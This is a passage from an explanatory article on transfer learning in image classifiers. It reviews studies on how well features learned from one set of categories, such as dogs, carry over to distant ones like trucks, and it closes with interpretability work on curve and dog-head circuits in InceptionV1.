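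Features from the distant categories also outperformed random ones. When Yosinski and colleagues froze untrained filters instead, accuracy fell quickly over the first two layers and was close to chance from the third onward. However, this is a weak comparison for the deeper layers, because training failed to converge with three random layers and the researchers thought that other settings might have given much better results. The near-perfect transfer of the early layers is stronger evidence that the categories share useful features.

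Someone reusing a dog network would probably lose more than the 25 points seen here. Dog breeds make up only about a quarter of the natural classes, which also include birds, mushrooms, fruit and coastlines. A network trained on all of these is likely to learn a wider range of shapes and textures than one trained on dogs alone. The new layers were also trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled images, far more than most people building a truck detector would have.

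### How accuracy falls with distance

The two splits suggest that distance between categories matters, but they provide only two points of comparison. Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, measured distance on a continuous scale. They used WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges nouns under broader and broader headings, and from which ImageNet takes its categories. Their measure, called Lin similarity, is

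$$\text{sim}(c_1, c_2) = \frac{2\,\text{IC}(\text{LCS}(c_1, c_2))}{\text{IC}(c_1) + \text{IC}(c_2)}, \qquad \text{IC}(c) = -\log p(c)$$

LCS is the lowest heading that covers both categories, and $p(c)$ is the share of all categories that fall under heading $c$. A heading that covers nearly everything has an information content (IC) close to zero, so two categories that share only such a heading have almost no similarity.

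The tiger cat, a kind of striped domestic cat, is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Yosinski and colleagues counted how many of these classes fall under various headings, and their counts allow a rough calculation of IC. A single class such as the tiger cat has $p = 1/1000$ and an IC of 6.91, using natural logarithms.

| Compared with a tiger cat | Lowest shared heading | Classes under it | Lin similarity |
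|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Cat family | 13 | 0.63 |
| Wolf | Carnivore | 158 | 0.27 |
| Pickup truck | Whole object | 949 | 0.01 |

Sariyildiz and colleagues used the much larger hierarchy of the full ImageNet collection, so their values differ from these. They looked for categories outside the standard 1,000 that had enough images, and removed any that contained one of the standard categories. They excluded "cat", for example, because the networks had already trained on tiger cats. This left 5,146 candidates. The researchers ranked these by similarity to the closest standard category and formed five levels of 1,000 categories each, from nearest to most distant.

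They then tested 31 networks by freezing each one and training a new output layer for each level. The results for ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, were typical:

| Categories | 1 training image per category | 16 images | All images (about 1.1 million or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar 1,000 | 45.0% | 71.0% | 75.8% |
| Level 1 (nearest) | 25.9% | 53.2% | 67.9% |
| Level 2 | 18.7% | 45.6% | 63.1% |
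| Level 3 | 16.7% | 42.0% | 59.0% |
| Level 4 | 15.1% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

With all the training images, accuracy fell from each level to the next for nearly every network. One exception was CLIP, a network trained on captioned images from the web, which scored 63.5 per cent on level 3 and 64.0 per cent on level 4. ResNet-50's frozen features remained useful even on distant categories. With one training photograph of each level 4 category, the new output layer was right about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing among 1,000 categories.

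Distance also had a bigger effect when labelled images were scarce. Level 4 accuracy was about three-quarters of the accuracy on familiar classes when all the images were available, but only a third with one image per category. Part of that difference arises because the network had already used the familiar classes' labels to learn its features, which gave those classes an unusual advantage.

To check whether the distant categories were simply harder to tell apart, whatever the network had trained on, Sariyildiz and colleagues fine-tuned a whole ResNet-50 on each level and compared it with the frozen version. The gap between the two widened as the categories became more distant. Greater difficulty alone would not explain this, so the frozen features seem less suited to the more distant categories.

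The network may also have seen some of the "unseen" categories during training. When the researchers inspected images that drew very confident predictions, they found several showing an "unseen" object that seemed to have appeared, unlabelled, in the training photographs. They didn't think this was common enough to change the results. A network trained on dogs could likewise have seen trucks, since a photograph of a dog in a street may well include one.

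### Labels can make features less reusable

Some networks that were better at the familiar classes were worse at the new ones. CutMix, a training method that pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels accordingly, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the familiar classes from 75.8 to 78.3 per cent but lowered its accuracy on level 3 from 59.0 to 54.7 per cent. A small vision transformer, DeiT-S, scored 79.6 per cent on the familiar classes, but its score of 57.9 per cent on level 4 was almost the same as the ordinary ResNet-50's.

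Training without labels had the opposite effect. DINO, a self-supervised method, trains a network to give similar representations to different views of the same image. A ResNet-50 trained this way on the same ImageNet photographs scored 74.8 per cent on the familiar classes, slightly less than the version trained with labels, but on level 4 it scored 62.6 per cent, compared with 58.1 per cent for that version. This fits the theoretical argument that training with class labels doesn't make a network keep differences the labels don't require, although DINO's training procedure also differs from the standard one in other ways.

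Kornblith and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary training settings. They compared 16 convolutional networks on 12 other image collections, including food, flowers, textures and aircraft. When they trained every network with the same settings, the correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on the new collections was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 after fine-tuning.

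With publicly available copies of the networks, however, the correlation for frozen features was weak. The researchers traced this to four training choices: label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability slightly below 1 for the correct class; dropout, which switches off random units during training; an extra output layer partway through the network; and the omission of a scaling step.

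Together these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but their effect on frozen transfer was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Two networks that classify dogs almost equally well could therefore differ considerably in how useful they are for building a truck detector. The choices mattered much less with fine-tuning, which can repair features that stay fixed in a frozen network.

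### A cat/truck detector from 30 photographs

Most of the experiments so far used plenty of labelled images for the new task or started from very large networks. Birchfield gives a small example with neither. He trained a convolutional network to tell aeroplanes from automobiles using 300 images of each from CIFAR-10, then reused it to tell cats from trucks with only 15 training images of each. He also trained the same kind of network on only the 30 cat and truck images.

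| Method | Average test accuracy | Standard deviation over 8 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from random weights | 63.6% | 6.8 points |
| Old features frozen, new output layer | 69.5% | 1.0 point |
| Old features fine-tuned | 76.7% | 1.2 points |

Chance accuracy is 50 per cent, so training from scratch achieved fairly little. Reusing the old features helped, and fine-tuning them helped more. The results also varied much less between runs. Birchfield attributes the gain to general features such as edges, patches of colour and textures.

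This pair of tasks can't show whether that is right. Automobiles and trucks both have wheels, windows and boxy outlines, and both tend to appear on roads. Features that detect automobiles could therefore help a lot in telling trucks from cats without being general at all. Training the network first to tell dogs from birds would have been a harder test. The eight runs also reused a single pre-trained network, so the small spread in the results doesn't include variation from the first round of training. Since there was no frozen, untrained network for comparison, it is unclear how much the earlier training helped when the network was frozen.

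With frozen features from an ImageNet ResNet-18, the same 30 photographs were enough for 98.1 per cent accuracy. This shows how little new data a task can need when a network has already learned a similar one. It doesn't test transfer to new categories, because ImageNet already includes cats and vehicles.

### Where reused features help little

Pre-training helps less as the number of labelled images for the new task grows. Kornblith and colleagues compared fine-tuned ImageNet networks with identical ones trained from random weights, and the fine-tuned networks did better in 189 of 192 combinations of network and image collection. But on two of the collections, pre-training made little difference. Their best network for identifying cars by make, model and year scored 93.3 per cent with pre-training and 92.7 per cent without it. For aircraft models, the figures were 89.0 and 88.8 per cent.

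The network was pre-trained on 12,455 ImageNet images of cars, more than the 8,144 training images in the specialised collection. However, ImageNet sorts its cars into only 10 broad types, such as sports cars, whereas the specialised collection has 196 classes. The ImageNet labels could be predicted with little information about details such as the shape of a particular manufacturer's headlights. Distance in WordNet would not reflect this difficulty, because all the new classes are cars.

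Training from random weights could match fine-tuning with quite a small number of images. On aircraft, it did so with 1,600 images, or 16 for each of 100 classes. With fewer images, pre-training still had a clear advantage. With the smallest training sets (47 to 800 images in total), training only a new output layer on frozen features did at least as well as fine-tuning. This differs from Birchfield's result with 30 images, but his pre-trained network had learned from only 600 images, so its features probably had more room for improvement.

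Pre-training also saved time, even when it didn't improve the final accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues measured how long one network took to reach 90 per cent of its best odds of a correct answer. Averaged over the collections, fine-tuning took 26 passes through the training images, while training from random weights took 444, about 17 times as many. The fine-tuning figure excludes the original training on ImageNet, which someone else had already done.

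Like ImageNet, all 12 of these collections consist of photographs gathered from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) instead chose six collections assembled for practical purposes: wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, retinal scans, satellite images, and pictures of skin lesions, diseased cassava leaves and proteins in cells. On each collection, they fine-tuned 19 networks trained on ImageNet, including three vision transformers.

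Among networks that scored above 70 per cent on ImageNet, higher ImageNet accuracy went with little improvement on most of these tasks. On four of the six collections, ten extra points on ImageNet went with a gain of half a point or less. The gain was about one point for the wildlife photographs and three for the proteins. Some of the networks could still improve. On the retinal scans, Fang and colleagues got better results by adding more variation in colour and geometry to the training images, while newer network designs made no significant difference.

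Fang and colleagues compared networks pre-trained on ImageNet with each other, so the flat trend doesn't mean that pre-training was useless. It does suggest that the near-perfect correlations in the earlier work depended partly on the new images resembling ImageNet's. If so, a dog network should have less trouble with trucks than with retinal scans, because dogs and trucks are both everyday subjects that people photograph with ordinary cameras.

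## Experiments that narrow the training labels or images

Most of the reused networks described so far had learned from hundreds of ImageNet classes. A dog/cat network learns only one distinction, from photographs of only two kinds of animal. The labels and the images can be narrowed independently. Researchers could label all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs "dog" or "not dog", which would keep the trucks, houses and mushrooms in the training images. They could also train a network to distinguish 120 breeds using only photographs of dogs. Experiments have tested each kind of narrowing separately, and the resulting losses in performance differ.

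### Fewer labels on the same images

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, kept ImageNet's images but used the WordNet hierarchy to merge its 1,000 classes into 127 broader ones. They trained AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network, on these labels from random weights, then fine-tuned it on other tasks. One task was to find each object in images from PASCAL, a collection with 20 categories, and draw a box around it. This task is scored from 0 to 100. Another was to assign each photograph in the SUN collection to one of 397 types of scene.

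| Labels in pre-training | Object detection (PASCAL) | Scene accuracy (SUN) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | 58.3 | 52.2% |
| 127 classes | 55.5 | 48.7% |
| No pre-training | 41.3 | 35.7% |

For object detection, pre-training with the 127 classes gave 84 per cent of the benefit of full pre-training (14.2 of 17.0 points). For scenes, it gave 79 per cent. These percentages are approximate because the figures for no pre-training come from other research groups.

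Merging the 1,000 labels into 486 classes did less harm than merging them into 127. Detection fell by 1.7 points and scene accuracy by 0.8, while the score for recognising human actions rose by 0.6. With all 1,000 labels but half the images, detection fell to 57.0, and with a quarter of the images it fell to 54.6. Merging the labels into 127 classes therefore lowered detection about as much as removing between half and three-quarters of the images.

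Fine-tuning can repair features that the coarse labels left poor, so it may hide some of the damage. Huh and colleagues also tested the networks without fine-tuning, giving each image the label of the image whose late-layer features were most similar. The 127-class network could tell apart original classes that its training labels had merged, with accuracy only about 15 per cent lower than that of a network trained on all 1,000 classes. This would have been impossible if each merged class had collapsed to a single point. The result fits Hui and colleagues' finding that collapse affects training images much more than new ones.

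Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, reduced the number of labels further, to as few as five. They fine-tuned their networks to identify 182 animal species in about 129,000 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, then tested them on photographs from other cameras. They mainly studied effective robustness, which is how far a network's score at new cameras exceeds the score predicted from its performance at familiar ones. For example, if networks that score 40 at familiar cameras usually score 20 at new ones, a network that scores 40 at familiar cameras and 27 at new ones has an effective robustness of 7.

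Merging ImageNet's labels into 232 classes lowered robustness only slightly. Reducing them to 85 and then 37 classes didn't lower it further, but reducing them to 17 did. Even networks pre-trained on five classes were significantly more robust than networks trained on the wildlife photographs alone. They weren't necessarily more accurate, because Ramanujan and colleagues warn that a change in pre-training can lower average performance without changing effective robustness.

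Training on detailed labels can improve accuracy on broad categories. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, trained 18-layer networks on about 13,000 ImageNet photographs of dogs and cats. One network learned only the labels "dog" and "cat", and scored 92.68 per cent on test photographs. Another learned five classes of dog and five of cat, and the researchers counted any dog class as "dog" and any cat class as "cat". It scored 94.67 per cent, with 27 per cent fewer errors. For fruit against vegetables, using 17 detailed labels raised accuracy from 89.65 to 93.15 per cent. On both tasks, a network trained with detailed labels on less than 40 per cent of the photographs did better than one trained with two labels on all of them.

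The advantage almost disappeared when the coarse task already had 20 classes (85.04 against 85.05 per cent). Chen and colleagues think that detailed labels encourage a network to learn more features, and that this matters less when the coarse labels already require many. This fits the theoretical argument that training on breed labels helps transfer, but Chen and colleagues didn't test their networks on new categories.

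### Eight broad classes and similarity to the brain

*Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) compares networks trained on very few labels with human and monkey vision. Young children distinguish living from non-living things, and natural from artificial ones, well before they can identify more specific categories. Mehta and Bonner asked whether such broad distinctions are enough to train a network whose representations resemble those in the brain.

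To make the labels, they first ran ImageNet's training images through a pretrained network, either AlexNet or CLIP. They then split the images at the median along the first principal component, the direction in which the network's representations varied most, to get two classes of equal size. A median split along the second component gave four classes, and a third split gave eight, so $n$ splits give $2^n$ classes. They then trained new networks from random weights to predict these classes. A label with eight possible values contains at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

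Mehta and Bonner compared the new networks with brains using representational similarity analysis. This method measures how much a network's responses differ between the two images in every possible pair, and does the same for a brain area. It then ranks the pairs by difference, for the network and the brain area separately, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. The brain data came from recordings of two macaques and scans of eight people. To compare the networks with behaviour, they used 4.7 million trials in which people looked at three objects and chose the odd one out.

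Networks with as few as eight classes were at least as similar to the higher visual areas of both species as a 1,000-class network was, and they did clearly better than it on the behavioural data. The best of them also outperformed every pre-trained model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, which had learned from far more images. Mehta and Bonner found the same general pattern in a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and another modern convolutional network.

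The labels may not have been so simple, because they came from a network that had already learned from 1,000 classes or from captions. Mehta and Bonner therefore also made eight classes by hand, combining three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A language model assigned each ImageNet class to one of the eight based on its name, and the researchers checked the results. The network trained on these labels matched the 1,000-class network in similarity to the human visual areas and exceeded it on the behavioural data, though it scored slightly below the network with CLIP-derived labels.

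Whether broad classes work depends on how they divide the images. When Mehta and Bonner split the images by raw pixel values, which mostly reflect properties such as brightness and contrast, the networks resembled the higher visual areas less than an untrained network did. The choice of classes also matters for trucks, because a "natural or artificial" label directly trains a network to separate dogs from trucks, while a "dog or cat" label, which also contains one bit, does not.

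High similarity to the brain doesn't guarantee accuracy on new categories. Suppose people compare images of a pug, a greyhound, a pickup truck and a fire engine, which make six pairs. They judge the two dogs most similar, then the two trucks, and rank the four dog–truck pairs below those. If a network gives both dogs one representation and both trucks another, it finds no difference within each group and the same difference for every dog–truck pair. Its rank correlation with the human judgments is still 0.83, even though its representations can't be used to tell a pug from a greyhound.

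Human judgments of similarity depend strongly on broad groups. When Mehta and Bonner plotted the results, animals, food and vehicles formed distinct clusters in both the human data and the eight-class network, but were more diffuse in the 1,000-class network. A network trained with eight classes on just 10,000 images also matched human judgments better than a 1,000-class network trained on all of ImageNet. This may depend more on how the measure scores networks than on how useful their features are. The network most similar to the macaques' primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual input, had no training at all. Mehta and Bonner accept that people need to learn more than a handful of broad distinctions to recognise detailed categories.

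### Fewer kinds of image

In all these experiments except the one on dogs, cats, fruit and vegetables, the networks still trained on a wide range of images. Huh and colleagues also removed every ImageNet class that overlapped with one of PASCAL's 20 categories, which include dogs, cats, cars and buses. A network pre-trained on the remaining 771 classes and then fine-tuned on PASCAL scored 57.8 on object detection, compared with 58.3 for one pre-trained on all 1,000 classes. Pre-training on Places, a collection of scenes, gave 53.8.

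A network can therefore learn good features for detecting dogs without any dog classes in its pre-training, as long as it is fine-tuned on labelled images of dogs. But the remaining 771 classes were very varied and probably included close relatives of most of the missing ones.

Removing classes at random also does little harm if the number of images stays the same. With 500,000 images, Huh and colleagues got a detection score of 57.1 from 500 classes and 57.0 from 1,000. With 125,000 images, the score was 50.6 from 125 classes and 49.8 from 1,000. But 125 random classes will normally include animals, vehicles, furniture and food, which makes them a much broader sample of the world than 120 breeds of dog.

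Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, restricted the subject of the images more systematically. They trained four ResNet-50 networks, each on a million images from a different collection: ImageNet, plants and animals (iNat21), scenes (Places365) or satellite images (GLC20). They used SimCLR, a self-supervised method that makes two altered copies of each image and trains a network to match each copy with its partner. SimCLR needs no labels, so any difference between the networks comes from the images alone. They then froze the features and trained a new output layer for each task on its full labelled training set.

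| Images in pre-training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on plant and animal species |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 64.4% | 37.3% |
| Plants and animals | 51.9% | 49.3% |
| Scenes | 49.1% | 29.2% |
| Satellite images | 37.2% | 18.7% |

Training on plants and animals lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 12.5 points, but the features were still good enough to identify the correct class out of 1,000 about half the time. Some of that success must come from ImageNet's own plants and animals, but not all of it. In Yosinski and colleagues' division, only 449 of the 1,000 classes are natural things, so a perfect score on those would give only 44.9 per cent overall. The other 7 points would have to come from man-made things, which means the network classified at least one in eight of those images correctly. The real proportion is probably much higher, since no network comes close to a perfect score on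 the natural classes.

This is some of the best evidence that features learned from living things can help identify objects. But it is a limited guide to what a network trained on dogs could do. The plant and animal collection covers 10,000 species, including many with shapes and textures that no dog has. The output layer also learned from more than a million labelled ImageNet photographs, and the comparison didn't include an untrained network.

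A network trained only on dogs would also have fewer training images. Cole and colleagues found that halving the pre-training images from a million to 500,000 lowered accuracy by only one or two points, but that reducing them from 250,000 to 50,000 often lowered it by more than ten. ImageNet's dog images, which number at least 87,840, fall within that second range. If a network trained on them did badly on trucks, the cause could be the small number of photographs rather than their subject. A fair test would compare it with a network trained on the same number of photographs from random classes.

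Ramanujan and colleagues made a similar comparison with larger groups of classes. They pre-trained some networks only on ImageNet's animals and others only on its inanimate objects, using around 600,000 images for each. After fine-tuning on the wildlife photographs, the networks pre-trained on objects were about as robust at new cameras as those pre-trained on animals, although the animal networks had slightly higher scores overall. Both kinds of network were much more robust than networks without pre-training. Hidden animals in the object photographs don't seem to explain the object networks' robustness, since experts had found both an animal and an object in only 1.1 per cent of a sample of ImageNet images.

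This transfer runs from objects to animals, the opposite direction from dogs to trucks. The result also follows fine-tuning on a large set of animal photographs, which could make up for weaknesses in the object features. Ramanujan and colleagues found a smaller benefit from pre-training on computer-generated fractals, which show neither animals nor objects. Part of the advantage of pre-training must therefore come from something more basic than familiarity with particular things.

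The subject of the pre-training images matters more for accuracy on closely related categories. *Large Scale Fine-Grained Categorization and Domain-Specific Transfer Learning* (Cui, Song and colleagues, 2018) compared networks pre-trained on ImageNet with networks pre-trained on iNaturalist, a collection of 5,089 plant and animal categories. After fine-tuning, the iNaturalist networks did much better on bird species, while the ImageNet networks did better on dog breeds. Cui and colleagues attribute this to iNaturalist's many similar birds and ImageNet's many similar dogs. A general collection with many dogs can thus prepare a network for dog breeds better than a collection devoted to living things.

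Cui and colleagues also proposed a way to choose pre-training images by measuring how different two collections look. They represent each category by the average of its image features, and calculate the least total movement needed to turn the first collection's set of averages into the second's:

$$d(S,T) = \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,\lVert g(s_i) - g(t_j)\rVert, \qquad \text{sim}(S,T) = e^{-0.01\,d(S,T)}$$

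Here $g(s_i)$ and $g(t_j)$ are the averages for category $i$ in the old collection and category $j$ in the new one, and $f_{ij}$ is the share of images moved from $i$ to $j$. Suppose the dog and truck averages are 20 apart. A collection of dogs then has a similarity of 0.82 to a collection of trucks. A collection of half dogs and half trucks has a similarity of 0.90 to the same trucks, because only half of its images have to move.

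Unlike distance in WordNet, this measure depends on appearance, but it needs a network that already represents both collections well. Cui and colleagues used one trained on JFT, a very large Google image collection. Someone with a network trained only on dogs couldn't rely on its features to measure how far trucks are from dogs, because those features might miss the differences that matter.

None of these experiments pre-trained a network on dogs alone and then tested it on trucks or houses, and the literature on pre-training data seems to contain no such test. The closest results involve all animals or all living things, which are much broader categories than dogs.

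### Which training classes help and which do harm

Instead of choosing a subject in advance, one can measure how much each training class contributes to a new task. In *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues trained 7,540 copies of ResNet-18, each on a different random half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then reused each network for new tasks, mostly with its features frozen. The influence of a class $C$ on a new image $t$ is

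$$\text{Infl}[C \to t] = \mathbb{E}_S\big[f(t;S) \mid C \subset S\big] - \mathbb{E}_S\big[f(t;S) \mid C \not\subset S\big]$$

where $S$ is the set of classes used in pre-training and $f(t;S)$ is the probability that the reused network gives to the correct label. Suppose the new image shows a frog. If networks trained with a certain class give "frog" an average probability of 0.80, and networks trained without it give 0.76, the influence of that class is 0.04. Each average covers roughly 3,770 networks, so differences in the other classes largely cancel out.

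Jain and colleagues rejected the simpler method of removing one class at a time, because many classes are nearly interchangeable. Removing one dog breed would probably change very little when more than a hundred others remain, even if removing every breed changed a great deal.

On CIFAR-10, the most helpful ImageNet classes were close relatives of the new ones, such as "tailed frog". But classes with no relative in CIFAR-10 also had an influence. "Starfish" had its greatest effect on images with a similar shape, and "rapeseed" on yellow-green ones. Learning about one thing can therefore affect the recognition of something unrelated if the two share a shape or colour.

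Pre-training classes can also have a harmful influence. Reused networks often classified one CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog as a horse. The "sorrel horse" class had a strong negative influence on that image. When Jain and colleagues removed the class from pre-training, the networks classified the image correctly more often. Classes such as "bookshop" and "jigsaw puzzle" had a negative influence on CIFAR-10 as a whole.

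Jain and colleagues then pre-trained new networks without the most harmful classes. They also tried keeping only the classes related to the new task, which they chose by looking for the new categories' parents and children in WordNet. These are some of the results with frozen features:

| New task | All of ImageNet | Harmful classes removed | Only related classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 83.4% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
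| CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 83.6% | 75.5% |
| Bird species | 38.4% | 39.2% | 26.7% |
| Dishes of food | 56.2% | 56.9% | 39.4% |
| Car models | 39.6% | 40.6% | 21.7% |

Keeping only related classes helped with pets but roughly halved accuracy on car models. Kornblith and colleagues point out that most breeds in the pet collection correspond directly to ImageNet classes, so the related classes already covered nearly all the distinctions the new task required. ImageNet's few car classes don't distinguish between makes and models. The wider range of classes evidently supplied features that the related ones did not, even though most had nothing to do with cars.

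Narrowing the classes also reduced the number of images, which probably accounts for part of the loss. Photographs of cars make up only about 1 per cent of ImageNet's training set. The results show that a small, closely related set can be worse than a large, general one, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from having fewer images.

Removing harmful classes raised average accuracy on 10 of the 11 tasks, though several gains were no larger than the variation between runs. The researchers tried removing different numbers of classes and reported the best result, which may slightly overstate the gains to expect in practice. But the improvements of 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on pets are unlikely to be due to chance, so more varied training images are not always better for a particular task.

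Huh and colleagues had found something similar when they divided ImageNet into 522 classes of mostly inanimate things and 478 of mostly living things. For each group, they compared a network trained only on that group with a network trained on both, whose last layer they then retrained on that group alone. The specialised network was more accurate for each group. When they divided the classes at random, so that each group contained classes related to those in the other, the network trained on both did better.

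So adding fire trucks to the training images didn't help this network classify dogs. Huh and colleagues suggest that training on unrelated classes may lead the weights to a solution that is hard to improve later. Alternatively, AlexNet may have had to spread a limited number of features over twice as many classes. When the researchers trained all the layers for much longer, images of living things did help the network classify inanimate ones, but not the other way round. They suggest this may be because photographs of buildings and clothes often contain people, while photographs of living things less often contain objects.

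In these comparisons, though, the specialised networks had hundreds of thousands of labelled photographs of their own categories, and images of other things help most when such photographs are scarce.

### One photograph and a trained teacher

Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, trained a network from random weights using a single photograph of a city. The network classified 69.0 per cent of ImageNet's test images correctly, although almost none of the 1,000 classes appear in the photograph.

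They first cut the photograph into a very large number of patches, which they rotated, distorted and recoloured. The labels for the patches came from another network, the teacher, which had already trained on the whole of ImageNet and had an accuracy of 69.5 per cent. For each patch, the teacher gave a probability for each of the 1,000 classes. The new network, called the student, learned to reproduce these probabilities by minimising

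$$L = \sum_{c} p^{t}_c \log \frac{p^{t}_c}{p^{s}_c}$$

where $p^t_c$ and $p^s_c$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for class $c$. The loss is zero when they agree on every class. This procedure is called knowledge distillation.

Asano and Saeed also divided all the logits by a constant before applying the softmax, which makes the smaller probabilities easier to learn from. Suppose there are only three classes, and a patch of wall gets logits of 4 for "palace", 1 for "panda" and 0 for "lifeboat". The probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. After division by 4, they become 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20. The student can now learn that the patch is slightly more like a panda than a lifeboat, even though it contains no panda. Such comparisons over many patches reveal a good deal about the features that the teacher uses for pandas.

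The result is therefore much weaker evidence for learning from one image than it first appears. The student trained on a single photograph, but it learned to copy the outputs of a teacher network trained on about 1.28 million labelled photographs, including pandas, lifeboats and trucks. If the teacher had been trained only on dog breeds, it could have given probabilities only for dog breeds, and the student would have had no truck output to copy.

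When Asano and Saeed passed on only the teacher's top answer for each patch, without the probabilities, accuracy fell to 43.8 per cent, still far above chance. But even a single answer draws on what the teacher learned about all 1,000 classes, because the teacher chose it from among them. In an experiment with CIFAR-10, the patches generally looked nothing like real members of the classes the teacher assigned to them, so the method didn't depend on that resemblance.

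The choice of image made a large difference. After 30 passes through the patches, a ResNet-50 student reached 52.2 per cent accuracy with the city photograph, 40.0 per cent with a less detailed picture of a bridge, and 0.1 per cent, or chance level, with random noise. A detailed photograph seems to contain enough edges, textures and shapes to activate many of the teacher's features. This supports the idea that very different categories share visual parts. It doesn't show that a network could discover which parts matter for trucks without labels from a person or network that had already learned to recognise them.

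Asano and Saeed compare their patches with the visual experience of babies, who see a small number of toys and people from many angles. As support, they report that patches from the city photograph worked better than patches from 1,000 ImageNet photographs, but the students in that comparison had different teachers. With the same ResNet-50 teacher and the same type of student, accuracy after 50 passes was 45.6 per cent for the city photograph and 50.9 per cent for the 1,000 photographs. Babies also have no equivalent of the teacher, which gives the student 1,000 probabilities for every patch.

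## What the units inside a trained network respond to

Accuracy scores couldn't show whether Mohamud and Brink's dog/cat network relied on long muzzles or on outdoor backgrounds to sort camels from beds. Another approach is to examine the units inside the network. In a convolutional network, a unit usually means one filter and the map of values it produces. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any single number that depends on the image and can have a meaning of its own. That includes a weighted sum of several filters' outputs, which researchers call a direction.

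### Three ways to find out what a unit detects

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run thousands of images through the network and collect those that give the unit its highest values. If they all show dogs' heads, the unit may detect dogs' heads, but if most of the dogs also wear collars, it could be detecting collars instead.

A second method, feature visualisation, creates an image that excites the unit. As *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains, the researcher can start from any image, such as random noise, and repeatedly adjust its pixels in the direction that raises the unit's value, $a$:

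$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

This works like a training step of size $\eta$, except that the pixel values, $x$, change and the weights stay fixed. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the unit's value, so the image for a unit that detects only collars should show collars without heads. But the image shows only what activates the unit most, and may leave out features that activate it less.

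Neither method shows whether the network uses the unit. To test that, researchers fix the unit's output at zero (ablation) and measure which answers change.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues used several kinds of evidence to study InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. One group of its units seemed to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit at a different angle. The images that activated these units most strongly showed curves, as did synthetic images generated to activate them. When the researchers rotated an image, one unit's value fell while the value of the unit for the next angle rose. They also found from the weights that each curve detector combines earlier detectors for short curves, with positive weights laid out along an arc, so it responds when many short curves line up into a longer one.

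Finally, Olah and colleagues set the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their explanation of how curve detectors work, and it behaved much like the learned ones. This is unusually good evidence for the explanation, because a detector built from a wrong one would probably behave differently. They acknowledge that something other than curves might still excite these units on rare occasions.

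### How the network assembles a dog's head

Detailed dog detectors help a network tell apart ImageNet's 120 dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many of them. Its first layers detect edges, then lines and curves. According to a summary in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, by the fifth layer it has detectors for circles, object boundaries, eyes and crude small heads. Later units respond to fur, snouts and tongues, and the network combines these signals to detect heads.

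The network recognises heads facing left or right using what Olah and colleagues call a circuit, a set of units and the weights that connect them. Over three layers, one group of units detects heads and parts of heads that face left, and a mirrored group detects those that face right. Negative weights between the groups let each suppress the other. In the next layer, units take input from both groups and respond to a head facing either way.

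A small example with invented numbers shows why the suppression matters. Let $L$ and $R$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. The two groups and the final head detector compute

$$L' = \max(0,\, L-R), \qquad R' = \max(0,\, R-L), \qquad H = L' + R'$$

A left-facing head with $L = 3$ and $R = 1$ gives $H = 2$, and so does its mirror image. A jumble of ears and snouts pointing both ways, with $L = R = 3$, gives $H = 0$. A unit that added $L$ and $R$ would give 4 for each head and 6 for the jumble, so it would respond most strongly to the jumble, which contains no proper head.

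Some units respond to a head joined to a neck, but only if the head is on the correct side. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this, since a detector that ignored position would have been easy to learn. The real circuit is more complicated than this example because it also connects parts directly to the final head detectors. When they published, the researchers had not yet tested their account of this circuit by editing its weights, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the curve detectors.

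### From cars to trucks

A middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1 contains a car detector. It has positive weights for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part. *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a set of reading notes on the essay, lists the car's body as another input. A truck also has windows above wheels, so a truck detector could reuse much of this circuit, but rather less of the one for dogs' heads:

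| Units in InceptionV1 | What they help detect | Likely use for trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Edges, lines, curves | Dogs and cars | Outlines, wheel arches, tyres |
| Fine detail beside a smooth area | Object boundaries | Separating a truck from a blurred background |
| Fur, snouts, tongues | Dogs' heads | Little |
| Left-facing and right-facing heads | Dogs' heads | Little |
| Wheels, windows | Cars | Direct |
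| Car bodies | Cars | Partial, perhaps best for pickups |

The last column is an inference from what the units respond to, and nobody tested it by building a truck detector. But it fits Yosinski and colleagues' finding that the first two layers transfer almost perfectly and later layers are more specialised. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in other convolutional networks, including some trained on scenes instead of objects, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

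A network trained only on dogs would therefore probably have the units in the first two rows. It might lack wheel and window units, which InceptionV1 could learn from ImageNet's labelled vehicles.

### One unit, several unrelated things

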